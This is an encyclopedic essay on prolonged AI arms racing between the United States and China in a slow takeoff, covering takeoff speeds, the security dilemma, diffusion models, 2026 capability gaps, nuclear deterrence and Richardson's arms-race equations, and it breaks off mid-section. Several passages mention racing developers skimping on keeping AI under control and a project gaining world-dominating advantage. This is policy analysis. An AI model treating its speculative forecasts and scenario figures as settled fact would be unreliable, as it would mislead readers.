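# Prolonged arms racing between closely matched AI powers in a slow takeoff

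## What is the worry about a long AI arms race?

In a prolonged AI arms race, two or more states stay near the frontier of artificial intelligence for years and keep building up against one another, without reaching either a victory or an agreement to stop. Writers usually have the United States and China in mind. People who worry about such a race expect the racing itself to cause harm, whoever is ahead. They expect developers to take less care to keep AI systems under control, armed forces to come to depend on AI that nobody understands well, and the rivals to go through repeated confrontations, any of which could become a war.

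Writers on AI first described a shorter race. Shulman (2011) compared a race towards an "intelligence explosion", a very rapid, self-reinforcing rise in what AI can do, with the race to build nuclear weapons. Shulman thought the AI race might differ in that a small research lead could bring an enormous military advantage, an accident during development could be catastrophic, and arms control treaties would be harder to verify and enforce. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) wrote that a race dynamic exists whenever one project fears that another will overtake it, even if the other project does not exist. The Allies, for example, hurried to build the atomic bomb partly because they wrongly believed Germany was close to having one. Bostrom expected racing projects to spend less on controlling what they built, and thought that a nation that saw itself losing might attack.

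Four years later, the political scientist Allan Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, set out a research agenda that included both dangers and added a slower one, value erosion from competition, in which each competitor repeatedly gives up some of what it cares about to stay powerful. This erosion can happen without a winner and gets worse with time, which makes it the closest precursor to the worry about a long race. Most later writing still assumes that the race has an end point. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) consider a race to reach superintelligence first, and warn that a state that races may lose to its rival, set off a war, or build something that no human controls. The worry about a long race includes the same dangers but doesn't assume an end point.

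### The argument as a chain of claims

Laid out in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. AI improves gradually enough that several states stay near the frontier.
2. None of them can use its AI to defeat the others cheaply or with any certainty.
3. Each still fears what would happen if it fell behind.
4. Out of that fear, governments and companies cut corners, which means that they accept more risk of accident or loss of control in order to have AI sooner.
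5. Armed forces, for the same reason, put AI to use early.
6. The rivals meet in repeated crises, and each crisis carries some chance of war.
7. No settlement ends the race. The rivals never find an arrangement that both prefer to more racing, and that both have reason to keep.

The implications depend on which of these claims are false. If progress comes in a jump and one state gains a clear lead, the danger is domination by that state, which calls for different remedies. If the states settle after a few years, the harms may still have been serious, but they stop accumulating. Careless development, early military use and repeated crises are fairly independent of one another. A government could be strict about safety testing and still rush AI into its navy, so evidence against one of these harms does not rule out the others.

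Going without a settlement matters so much because risk accumulates. If racing carried a constant 2% chance of disaster each year, to pick a number for illustration, the chance of disaster over ten years would be about 18%. The yearly chance could instead fall as people learn from accidents, or rise as the systems grow more powerful, and much of the disagreement about long races is about which of these will happen.

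It is also not obvious why states should dread falling behind if none of them can win decisively. One reason is that nobody knows in advance how much a lead will be worth, and a lead that turns out to be modest may look potentially decisive while it is growing. The other is that a state that falls behind could still lose a great deal, such as a disputed territory or the confidence of its allies. Rendall and colleagues similarly argue that fears of a first strike, even if unjustified, could make states quick to attack in a crisis. The argument therefore requires only that governments think falling behind might be fatal.

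### How slow is a slow takeoff?

The "takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability at research to far beyond it. Bostrom distinguished how long the takeoff lasts from how long it will be before it starts, since someone can expect human-level AI to be a long way off and still expect a very fast takeoff.

Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. A fast one lasts minutes, hours or days, so the outcome depends on preparations people have already made. A moderate one lasts months or years. A slow one, which Bostrom thought improbable, lasts decades or centuries, long enough for governments to try one approach after another and for nations that fear an AI arms race to negotiate treaties and design ways to enforce them.

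In 2018 Paul Christiano, a researcher on how to make AI systems do what people intend, proposed a different test, which AI Impacts, a research group, lists alongside Bostrom's definition based on calendar time. Under Christiano's test, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles over a single year. At 3% growth a year, the world economy takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires about 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff would involve extraordinary growth before output first doubled in a single year. Christiano expected a slow takeoff because he thought a worse version of a technology is easier to build than a good one, and a worse version of general AI would already have a very large effect.

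A takeoff can pass this test and still leave a government very little time. Christiano gave an example in a reply to an online essay, *A slow takeoff might still look fast*. In his example, AI can substitute perfectly for human workers, so total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. Starting from about 1% of human output, AI reaches 4% after one year, 11% after two, 33% after three, and equals human output after four. Total output roughly doubles over those four years, with the help of a little ordinary growth in human output. In the fifth year AI output grows to three times human output, and the total doubles again. The takeoff counts as slow because a four-year doubling came before the first one-year doubling. But at the end of the second year, a government would have seen AI producing only about a tenth as much as people, and three years later AI would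 be producing three times as much as people.

This example is right at the edge of the test, and Christiano came to think the actual takeoff might be too. In the same reply, Christiano raised the probability of a *fast* takeoff, by this definition, from 30% to between 40% and 50%, but placed almost all of it on cases close to the boundary. In those cases, the label would depend on whether AI output grows slightly more or slightly less than threefold a year, a difference that would matter little to a foreign ministry.

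Tom Davidson's model of takeoff gives a similar picture. As *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* summarises it, AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. The whole process fits in about four years, the length of a US presidential term. The essay describes this as the kind of takeoff people used to call slow, a name Davidson considers a mistake. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* proposes "smooth" and "sharp" instead, because readers hear "slow" and assume that powerful AI is a long way off.

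Another problem with using world output as a yardstick is that AI might make little difference to the economy until it is close to transforming it, which is the main point of *A slow takeoff might still look fast*. AI might also shift military power before it affects growth figures. The time rivals have to react is what matters for an arms race, so a slow takeoff here means one that lasts years or longer. This includes all of Bostrom's slow range and the upper part of his moderate range.

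The worry seems most serious towards the short end of that span. Bostrom wrote that in a takeoff lasting months or years, people would not have enough time to build new political systems or surveillance regimes, though they could apply existing ones. Several years would give the powers ample time to build data centres and military units, but perhaps not enough to invent an inspection system and persuade a rival to accept it.

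### Rivals who cannot defeat each other

Bostrom defined a leading project's decisive strategic advantage as technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". A state could have the world's best AI, earn a great deal of money from it and win most of its diplomatic arguments, and still fall well short of that. Bostrom treated as a separate question whether a project with such an advantage would use it to suppress its competitors.

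Near-peers are rivals so close in AI and military power that none can be sure of defeating another without heavy losses. A state whose AI is a year behind can remain a near-peer if it has nuclear forces that would survive an attack, because attacking it would still put the leader's own cities at risk. A state with equally good AI but hardly any armed forces might not be one. How long rivals stay near-peers depends partly on how quickly a leader's advances spread to followers and on whether the same lead in AI gives a bigger advantage as the technology improves.

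A world with several powers near the frontier is called multipolar. Scholars of international relations usually reserve that word for three or more great powers and call a world of two "bipolar". In writing about AI, "multipolar" means that no single power dominates, so a contest between the United States and China alone counts as multipolar.

An arms race is a sustained build-up in which each side builds largely in response to the other. Much AI investment does not fit that description. Companies build data centres because customers pay for the services they provide, and any that a country would have built without a rival are part of ordinary economic growth. The distinction is hard to apply because a government can justify the same data centre as a response to a rival or as an economic investment. It still matters, because reassuring a rival can slow a build-up only to the extent that it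 is driven by fear rather than demand.

### The security dilemma

States can end up in an arms race without any of them wanting one. The scholar John Herz called this mechanism the security dilemma in 1950. No world government protects states from one another, so each must see to its own safety. Suppose one state strengthens its forces purely to be safer. Its neighbours can see its forces but not its intentions, so they feel less safe and strengthen their own. The first state now faces better-armed neighbours and concludes that it was right to worry. All of them have spent more without becoming safer.

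The mechanism does not explain every rivalry. Nazi Germany's neighbours in the 1930s were right that it meant to attack, and restraint would have made matters worse. Observers often cannot tell whether two heavily armed powers are both frightened or one is greedy, and the powers themselves may not be able to tell either.

In 1978 the American political scientist Robert Jervis asked why the dilemma is severe at some times and mild at others, and gave two conditions. One is whether attack or defence has the advantage. When attack does, a small edge in weapons is worth a lot, striking first pays, and a state cannot afford to wait and see what its neighbour intends. The other condition is whether offensive and defensive arms can be told apart. Where they can, a frightened state can buy arms that protect it and threaten nobody, and its neighbours can learn something about its intentions from what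 it buys. The two conditions together give four situations:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive arms look alike** | Very intense dilemma; arms races likely, cooperation unlikely | Intense dilemma, but a state may be able to make itself safer without endangering others |
| **Observers can tell them apart** | Little dilemma, though aggression may still pay at some later time | Little or no dilemma; states can spend the money on other things |

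It is harder to tell military AI from civilian AI than to recognise a tank or submarine as a weapon. The same model can write accounting software, find weaknesses in a country's own power grid so that engineers can repair them, and find weaknesses in another country's grid. A data centre looks the same from a satellite whichever of these tasks it is doing, and it can switch between them in an afternoon. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers on AI that could match people at most mental work, presents traditional arms control as ill-suited to such systems. One of its proposals is an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian applications.

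Even a state that knew what a rival's AI was for would struggle to tell how much of it the rival had. Rendall and colleagues write that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and they regard present methods of measuring what AI systems can do as imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could both go to war expecting to do well, because they had drawn opposite conclusions from the same evidence about who was stronger, or because one did not know that the other had already broken into its networks.

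Whether AI gives attackers the advantage is disputed. AI can improve a country's cyber defences, but it is also a powerful tool for getting through them. Rendall and colleagues list several reasons to expect attackers to gain. AI could help to design new biological weapons, or find the submarines and mobile missile launchers on which nuclear deterrence relies. They also list a missile shield that lets nothing through, because a state that no longer feared retaliation could attack whenever it liked. On the other side, they cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could frustrate such schemes and that even a superintelligent AI would struggle to overcome these countermeasures.

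The political scientist Charles Glaser argues that although most weapons serve both attack and defense, they can be judged by their net effect, which is whether attacking is easier when both sides have the weapon than when neither does. Nobody can yet answer that for AI as a whole, and the answer may well differ between cyber operations, biological weapons and nuclear forces. AI therefore belongs in the upper row of Jervis's table, where offensive and defensive forces can't be told apart, but we don't yet know whether it belongs in the column where attack has the advantage or the one where defense does. Governments will have to choose their forces based on what they believe, before the question is settled. Before 1914, Europe's strategists planned for war in the belief that attack had the advantage, and the war showed that they were wrong.

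## Would a slow takeoff keep rivals close, and how close are they now?

A long race would require several states to stay near the frontier for years. That might not happen, because one state could pull away as progress speeds up, or the gap between the United States and China could already be too wide.

### Why gradual progress might keep rivals close

People who expect rivals to stay close usually compare AI to the Industrial Revolution. Britain industrialised first, but inventions kept coming from many places, and other countries bought, copied or stole the ones they lacked. Paul Christiano has compared the arrival of advanced AI to an Industrial Revolution running 10 to 100 times faster. On this view, sudden jumps are rare, and no single project is likely to out-invent the rest of the world combined. The leader's discoveries spread to followers through publication, imitation, hiring or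 theft, a process called diffusion. If a leader pulled away anyway, weaker powers could form a coalition against it.

Recent AI progress has been fairly free of sudden jumps. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, combines many standard tests into one index of AI capabilities. The best score has risen roughly linearly, by 14 points a year, since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this ability have improved by 6 points a year. Reasoning was therefore a big advance, but it sped up progress without causing a sudden jump in scores. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model only four months after OpenAI.

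### Kokotajlo's argument from a thirty-year lead

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo accepted Christiano's picture but drew a different conclusion from it. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), he estimated that even in a gradual takeoff, there is at least a 30% chance that a single project could take over the world if it chose to.

Kokotajlo claimed that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have defeated the whole world as it stood 30 years earlier. A single ironclad could have beaten a fleet of the wooden ships it replaced, and Germany's forces of 1939 would have overwhelmed the armies of 1910. No state had a 30-year lead, because a handful of industrial powers advanced together and kept one another in check. But if technology moves 10 to 100 times faster, 30 years of progress would take 0.3 to 3 years, and leads of that length are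 common among technology companies.

A project could keep such a lead even if it invented more slowly than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo imagined projects that all use published ideas and keep some of their own secret. The project with the most secret ideas is ahead, even if it produces only a small share of the world's ideas. Kokotajlo expected these ideas to stay secret long enough to preserve the lead, because faster technology would not make spies ten times better at their work. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme, and still took four years longer to build a bomb. Kokotajlo was not very worried about coalitions either, because AI research depends on small numbers of gifted people talking face to face, which makes it harder to pool than trade. A coalition that did pool its research would be another project that might dominate.

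Kokotajlo later withdrew the argument. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage) explains that the argument confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a leader has 100 secret ideas. If its rival finds 100 ideas a year, the leader is a year ahead. If progress speeds up and the rival finds 1,000 a year, the same 100 ideas put the leader only about five weeks ahead. To stay a year ahead, it would need 1,000 secret ideas.

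Kokotajlo compared rival AI projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. If each project relies entirely on its own ideas, the distance between the cars grows but the gap remains three seconds. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from the public pool, a strong wind is also pushing both cars equally, so the distance grows only slightly and the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically. For a leader that contributes only a small share of overall progress, keeping a three-year lead through a gradual takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years during the 20th century.

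This moved Kokotajlo much, but not all, of the way towards the people the 2019 essay had criticised. Kokotajlo still thought a decisive advantage was "probably" more likely than in earlier technological revolutions, and that a corporation doing 30% of the relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably get one. Christiano agreed that a major world power could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress accelerated, but had doubts about companies and other smaller groups. The rivals in a long arms race are major powers, so the two disagree less about this case than their exchange suggests.

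One reader asked whether the power to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas after all, and Kokotajlo answered "maybe". The answer affects whether a steady six-month lag becomes more dangerous as progress accelerates. If success in war depends on how much better one side's systems are, the follower's position keeps getting worse, because each month brings a larger improvement. The lag is no more dangerous than before if success depends instead on how soon the follower can copy or counter a weapon.

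### How long would a follower need to catch up?

The economist Li Gan has put diffusion into an equation. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, used it to ask how long a pause in AI development could last, which is a later subject, but it also helps to explain why a follower stays close. With L for the leader's capability and F for the follower's, the follower's rate of progress is:

```
dF/dt = a · e^(γt) · φ(F)  +  δ · (L − F)
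```

The first term is the follower's own research. It starts at speed *a*, grows at rate γ as the follower installs more computing power, and gets a further boost, φ, as better AI systems help with the research. The second term is diffusion, which closes a fixed share, δ, of the remaining gap each month and falls to zero if the follower catches up.

The example is easiest to follow if the follower's own research runs at a constant speed. Call the initial gap 100 points. A follower that keeps pace six months behind covers 100 points every six months, or 16.7 a month. Suppose that 13.3 of those come from diffusion and 3.4 from its own research. Then the leader stops. The follower at first goes on gaining at nearly its old speed, but as the gap closes there is less left to copy. After six months it is still 31 points behind and is gaining fewer than 8 a month. It needs 12 months in all. The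 general formula is

```
catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / δ
```

where *u* is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment the leader stops. Here *u* is about 3.9 and δ about 0.133, which gives 12 months. In Gan's full version, where research speeds up, diffusion supplies about 81% of the follower's initial progress and closes 10.6% of the gap each month.

A follower that is equally far behind for a different reason can be much more dangerous to a leader that stops. If it has as much computing power as the leader and copies nothing, it catches up in 4.4 months. That is less than its six-month lag because computing power keeps growing, so the follower has more chips than the leader had at the same stage. A government therefore learns little from the lag alone about how long it could safely pause.

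Gan did not measure any of these numbers. The six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time are scenario inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the 81% follows from them. That result is sensitive to both inputs. In the simpler constant-speed version, with the catch-up time still at 12 months, diffusion's share rises to 94% if the lag is four months and falls to 58% if it is eight.

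The equation gives both of Kokotajlo's kinds of lead, in capability and in time. If the leader moves at a steady speed, the capability gap settles at the difference between the leader's speed and the follower's own research speed, divided by δ. Dividing that gap by the leader's speed gives the lag in time, which can never exceed 1/δ. At Gan's rate, that limit is a little over nine months, however fast the leader goes, while the capability gap has no upper limit. But this result depends on the follower absorbing a fixed *share* of the gap. If leaks and spies instead deliver a fixed *number* of ideas a month, which is closer to what Kokotajlo assumed about spying, a fast enough leader keeps extending its lead in time as well.

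### How far behind are Chinese models?

The usual measure of the gap is the number of months since an American model first performed as well as the best Chinese model does now. On Epoch AI's index, every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) ran its own tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put the model about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI's later *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, was about as capable overall as a model OpenAI had released six months earlier. In cybersecurity, it matched an American model only four months older. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and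 run, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. This gap is a rough guide to China's position because Chinese companies make the strongest open-weight models.

Even a single organisation's figures can point to different lags. Epoch AI estimates that China is four months behind, which it reports as a gap of 8 index points. At the frontier's long-run pace of 14 points a year, 8 points is nearly seven months of progress. Both figures can be right if the frontier moved unusually fast in early 2026, or moved in steps, but people arguing about how close China is will quote whichever one supports their case.

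The sharpest dispute came in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic in one set of coding tests. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described the release as ending the assumption that China was six to 12 months behind. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that China had caught up. But much of the evidence came from Moonshot. Of the 35 tests that Moonshot published, Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). In *Import AI 465* (2026), Jack Clark suspected that Moonshot had tuned the model for well-known tests at some cost to its general ability. Clark co-founded Anthropic, a competitor, but the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reached a similar view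 in *On Kimi K3*. He put the model at least four months behind, with a best guess of six, and added that "the months are denser now".

Government testers found a much larger gap in cyber capabilities, which matter to armed forces. Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI judged Kimi K3 significantly below the most recent frontier models at cyber tasks, including writing code that exploits security flaws (*Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). It scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability*, 2026).

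Percentages tend to make the two countries look closer. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, put the gap between their best models at 2.7% in March 2026. According to Fudan University's summary, this figure compares one American and one Chinese model on Arena, a website that ranks models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. People can like two models' answers almost equally even when one model is much better at difficult research. Bloomberg Intelligence, using a different measure, put the gap at 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the preceding year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published by the state-run China Daily, put it at about 3%. Seven weeks later, the headline of Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under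 threat as models may fall behind* (2026) raised the possibility of a nine-month lag.

The independent tests of 2026 suggest that the best Chinese models are four to eight months behind the best American ones overall, and further behind in some kinds of cyber work. The lag probably shrank a little between spring and summer. But these tests compare only released models. If American companies are holding back much stronger models, as Kokotajlo thought leading companies would, the true gap is wider than the tests show.

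### Computing power, money and adoption

The gap in model quality is small next to the gap in resources. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 18 times as much computation to train GPT-5 as DeepSeek used for V3.1, released in the same month of 2025, although it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese AI, according to AI Index figures reported by The Next Web (2026). That comparison overstates the difference in total spending because it leaves out Chinese government money, but the American industry is still better funded.

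So large an advantage gives a lead of only some months, partly because of diffusion and partly because extra computing power brings diminishing returns. Gan assumes in the model that a laboratory has to quadruple its computing power to double the speed of its research, in which case 18 times the power would give only about four times the speed. Chinese companies have also had more reason to economise. According to Bloomberg Intelligence's analysts, American laboratories rely on plentiful chips from Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, while Chinese ones accept some loss of performance in exchange for efficiency.

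A race that lasts years could change the balance of resources. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* calls hardware America's clearest advantage, though one with limitations, and says China's edge in energy is growing. Chips are scarce now, but a country that eventually makes its own good chips will still need electricity to run them. China also has more companies that could take the lead if one fell behind. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American companies at the frontier and dozens of strong Chinese developers. A government trying to hold China back would therefore gain little by crippling one firm.

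Adoption is harder to rank. China leads in robots and research publications, according to Caixin Global's (2026) summary of the AI Index, while the United States produced 50 notable models in 2025 to China's 30. A state that puts slightly worse AI into its factories, ports and armed forces sooner could end up stronger than one that has a better model but is slower to use it. Chinese models are also often cheap. Axios reported that Kimi K3 cost 40% less than an American model it outranked on Arena.

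### What widens the gap, and what narrows it

The United States has tried to widen the gap mainly by restricting sales of advanced chips and the machines that make them, starting in October 2022. Rendall and colleagues note that Washington has repeatedly loosened the rules, including by allowing Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Supporters of such sales argue that they keep China dependent on American chips, while opponents argue that they give away part of the American lead in computing power, the area where that lead is greatest.

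Gan compared hardware restrictions with tighter security at the leader's laboratories. In the example with a 12-month catch-up time, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, which represents hardware restrictions, lengthens the catch-up time to 13.3 months. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5 months, and halving diffusion, the progress the follower gets by copying the leader, lengthens it to 14.9. This ranking reflects the assumption that the follower gets most of its progress by copying. In the constant-speed version, a 10% cut in diffusion and a 10% cut in the follower's own research each add about 0.6 months when diffusion supplies 80% of progress. If diffusion supplies less, the cut in research adds more time than the cut in diffusion. Chips therefore matter more, and secrecy less, as Chinese laboratories get better at their own research.

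Distillation lets a developer copy a rival's model without spying. The developer sends the model large numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Mowshowitz thinks Moonshot built Kimi K3 partly this way, and The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain Kimi K3's weakness in cyber work. One possible reason is that American companies restrict what their public models will do for would-be hackers, so the answers contain little about hacking for another model to learn. American companies have begun trying to stop distillation, and Ahmed lists their crackdown among the pressures on Chinese laboratories, alongside export controls and the state of Chinese chips. If the crackdown works, it will reduce the diffusion term in Gan's equation without any new export rules.

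When a Chinese company publishes a model's weights, developers in the United States and third countries can study and build on it. This openness has not been enough to close the gap between open and closed models. The best closed model's lead over the best open one on Arena grew from 0.5% in August 2024 to 3.3% in the 2026 AI Index.

Chinese companies could stop publishing their models' weights, or their government could forbid it. That would probably have little effect on the gap with the United States now, since ideas still flow mostly from the leader to the follower. It could matter more if China caught up. If both governments then kept their best work at home, each would know less about the other's, and the flow of ideas that Kokotajlo came to see as keeping rivals close would weaken in both directions.

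### Are both countries racing for the same thing?

American officials often talk about AI as a contest with a winner. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do most mental work as well as capable people. President Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and his administration called its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*.

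Chinese officials describe a different goal. Kyle Chan told a US congressional committee in April 2026 that China's policymakers want AI to raise output across the economy and are not trying to achieve AGI. National programmes such as "AI Plus" aim to bring AI into manufacturing, health care, education and government services. Rendall and colleagues similarly conclude that China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as though it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They also see less secrecy and less control over technology than in the nuclear arms race. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI policy researcher whom they quote, goes further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, concluding that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which gain if Congress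 believes that regulating them would let China win.

This is stronger evidence that China has not declared a race to superintelligence than that it is not racing at all. A government that was behind would have good reason to keep quiet about such a programme, and Rendall and colleagues qualify their judgement with the words "in public". Chinese companies may have higher ambitions than their government. Chan also told Congress that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for both attack and defence. And a company that wants the best AI for running factories will build many of the same things as one trying to reach superintelligence.

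American policy doesn't always match American slogans, either. Rendall and colleagues take the sale of H200 chips to China as a sign that Washington has not consistently adopted a racing posture. A government that really believed the first country to reach superintelligence would rule the world would be unlikely to sell those chips to its rival.

On balance, the two governments seem to have different goals for AI. The United States spends more on frontier AI and emphasizes it more in official rhetoric, while China puts more of its declared effort into using AI widely. The present rivalry is therefore a weaker case of an arms race than American speeches suggest, because each country would have built much of its AI even without a rival. This offers little reassurance about the future, since fear alone can start a race, as Bostrom pointed out. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel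 compelled to race if the American story of a race takes hold. The two countries could also come to fear each other's AI even if they want it for different purposes, because a model built to run factories can also help plan an attack.

### Could other states change the picture?

No third country is close to the frontier today. Other countries matter to the contest mainly because the two leaders depend on them. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and the Netherlands makes the machines needed to produce the best ones. American chip controls work only as long as governments such as these cooperate, so the United States already leads a coalition of sorts. This coalition supports the front-runner, whereas the argument that rivals will stay close predicts a coalition against it.

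Researchers at Chatham House, a British research institute, expect other states to become more independent, though they call their projections speculative. They point to growing defence budgets, new companies making AI for both military and civilian use in places such as South Korea, Israel, Ukraine and the European Union, and a widespread wish to rely less on either superpower. They divide the AI race into three contests: building the most advanced models, spreading AI through the economy, and finding new uses for it. Smaller countries have little chance in the first but could do well in the other two, particularly if investors tire of paying for ever larger data centres and money moves to cheap, open models.

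Such a world would be multipolar in a looser sense than the worry about a long race requires. South Korea or France could have excellent military AI and still be unable to threaten the United States or China with defeat, though they could make it harder for either to win. Open weights already give them models only months behind the frontier, and a leader that tried to turn a modest advantage into domination would have to deal with all of them. These countries could also make the rivalry harder to manage, because an ally with capable AI could start a crisis that neither Washington nor Beijing wanted.

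## Why would rivals who cannot win keep arming instead of settling?

A race between rivals who stay within a few months of each other could still end if one of them won or if they agreed on terms. Nuclear weapons are the main reason to think that neither can win. It is less obvious why they might fail to agree, since an agreement would save both of them a great deal.

### Would nuclear weapons still prevent a victory?

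James Fearon argues in the Perry World House collection that even a state with far better AI could not safely invade a rival whose nuclear forces would survive an attack. Before nuclear weapons, a state usually had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities, so large, rich countries were safer than small, poor ones. A nuclear-armed state can destroy cities even while it is losing on the battlefield. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. By the same reasoning, a great power that became several times richer than its rival through AI still could not conquer it.

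To escape this, an attacker would have to destroy almost all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once, or stop almost all of them from arriving. Fearon thinks AI is unlikely to make either possible. A disarming strike would have to hit submarines, mobile missile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at the same moment, in an operation with thousands of steps that nobody can rehearse. For example, if a plan had 1,000 independent steps and each was 99.9% reliable, everything would go right only 37% of the time. Backups would improve the odds, but the attacker could not test its estimate of those odds beforehand.

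The defender also has many cheap ways to make its nuclear deterrent harder to defeat. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, missile submarines could hide in Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where enemy submarine hunters cannot follow. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a nuclear bomb smuggled in with a shipment of drugs. A cyberattack on the systems that carry launch orders would probably disable them only temporarily, and a frightened government could cut them off from outside networks more thoroughly than it does now.

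The main challenge to this argument, raised by Rendall and colleagues, is that AI could find submarines and mobile launchers. Submarines survive because the ocean is large and they leave faint traces, and launchers survive because they can move before the next satellite passes. AI that combined sonar, satellite images and intercepted signals might find patterns that human analysts miss. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) treat the defeat of nuclear deterrence as a condition for superintelligence to give anyone a decisive military advantage, and they assume for the sake of argument that it would happen. Fearon answers that a defender can add decoys almost without limit. He cites the researcher Edward Geist, who argues that the search may be too complex for any computer. Fearon doesn't need a claim that strong, because the defender only has to keep the attacker from being nearly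 certain of destroying every weapon.

Fearon seems to have the better case when the defender has time to adapt. His case is weaker for a country whose nuclear forces are small or slow to change, and he concedes that he has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of an enemy's officers. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, adds that stability depends more on what leaders expect AI to do than on what it can do.

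On this account, rivals can keep arming even though deterrence prevents victory. If AI made a first strike even slightly more promising, Fearon would expect the threatened state to add weapons, decoys and new means of delivery until it could retaliate reliably again. Similarly, Russia's worries about American missile defence appear to have contributed to its development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile shield could stop. The rivals would also still have plenty to compete over. Fearon compares great-power conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, in which the stronger side can overpower the weaker, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. Better AI could still help a country take territory that its rival does not value enough to run that risk.

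### Richardson's arms-race equations

The English mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson, a pioneer of weather forecasting, described in the first half of the 20th century how a build-up of this kind can feed on itself. Let x be one state's arms and y its rival's. The first state's arms grow at the rate

```
dx/dt = ky − ax + g
```

Here *k* is how strongly the state reacts to its rival's arms, and *a* is how much the burden of its own arms slows its buildup. The last term, *g*, represents reasons to arm even if the rival had no arms, such as an old grievance. The rival has an equation of the same form.

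If the two states are identical and start level, x and y are always equal, and each state's arms grow at a rate of (k − a)x + g. Take g = 1 and a = 0.4. With k at 0.3, the rate is 1 − 0.1x, so arms level off at 10. With k at 0.5, the rate is 1 + 0.1x, so arms grow without limit. The two kinds of race would be hard to tell apart early on. If both states start from zero and time is counted in years, each has 1.8 units of arms after two years with k at 0.3, and 2.2 with k at 0.5. After 20 years the figures are 8.6 and 64.

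For AI, *x* might be the computing power that a country devotes to frontier models, or the size of its AI-equipped forces. *k* would be large if every new Chinese model led Washington to spend more, and every new American model led Beijing to do the same. *a* would include the price of chips, shortages of electricity and public opposition to data centres, while *g* would consist largely of commercial demand. If neither state in the example reacted to the other, each would settle at *g*/*a*, or 2.5 units. The arms race therefore accounts for 7.5 of the 10 units that each has when *k* is 0.3.

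When *k* is close to *a*, small changes in *k* have a large effect on the final level of arms. Cutting *k* from 0.3 to 0.2 halves that level to 5, and raising it to 0.35 doubles the level to 20. AI might also reduce *a* over time, by making countries richer or chips cheaper, and a race that had been levelling off could then start to grow without limit. A state with a low *k* can compensate for a rival with a high one, but only up to a point. If one state has a *k* of 0.5 and the other 0.3, with *a* still at 0.4 for both, the race levels off, but at 90 units for the first state and 70 for the second.

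In Richardson's model, each state reacts to its rival without considering how the rival will respond, asking what it wants or offering it a deal. Richardson thought the equations described what people would do if they did not stop to think. Real governments can foresee a build-up, so a full explanation must include why they would not negotiate a settlement.

### Deals that both sides would prefer to war

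Fearon (1995) asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* why rivals fight instead of settling. Fighting destroys things that both sides value, so they should be able to agree in advance on roughly the outcome they expect and avoid the destruction.

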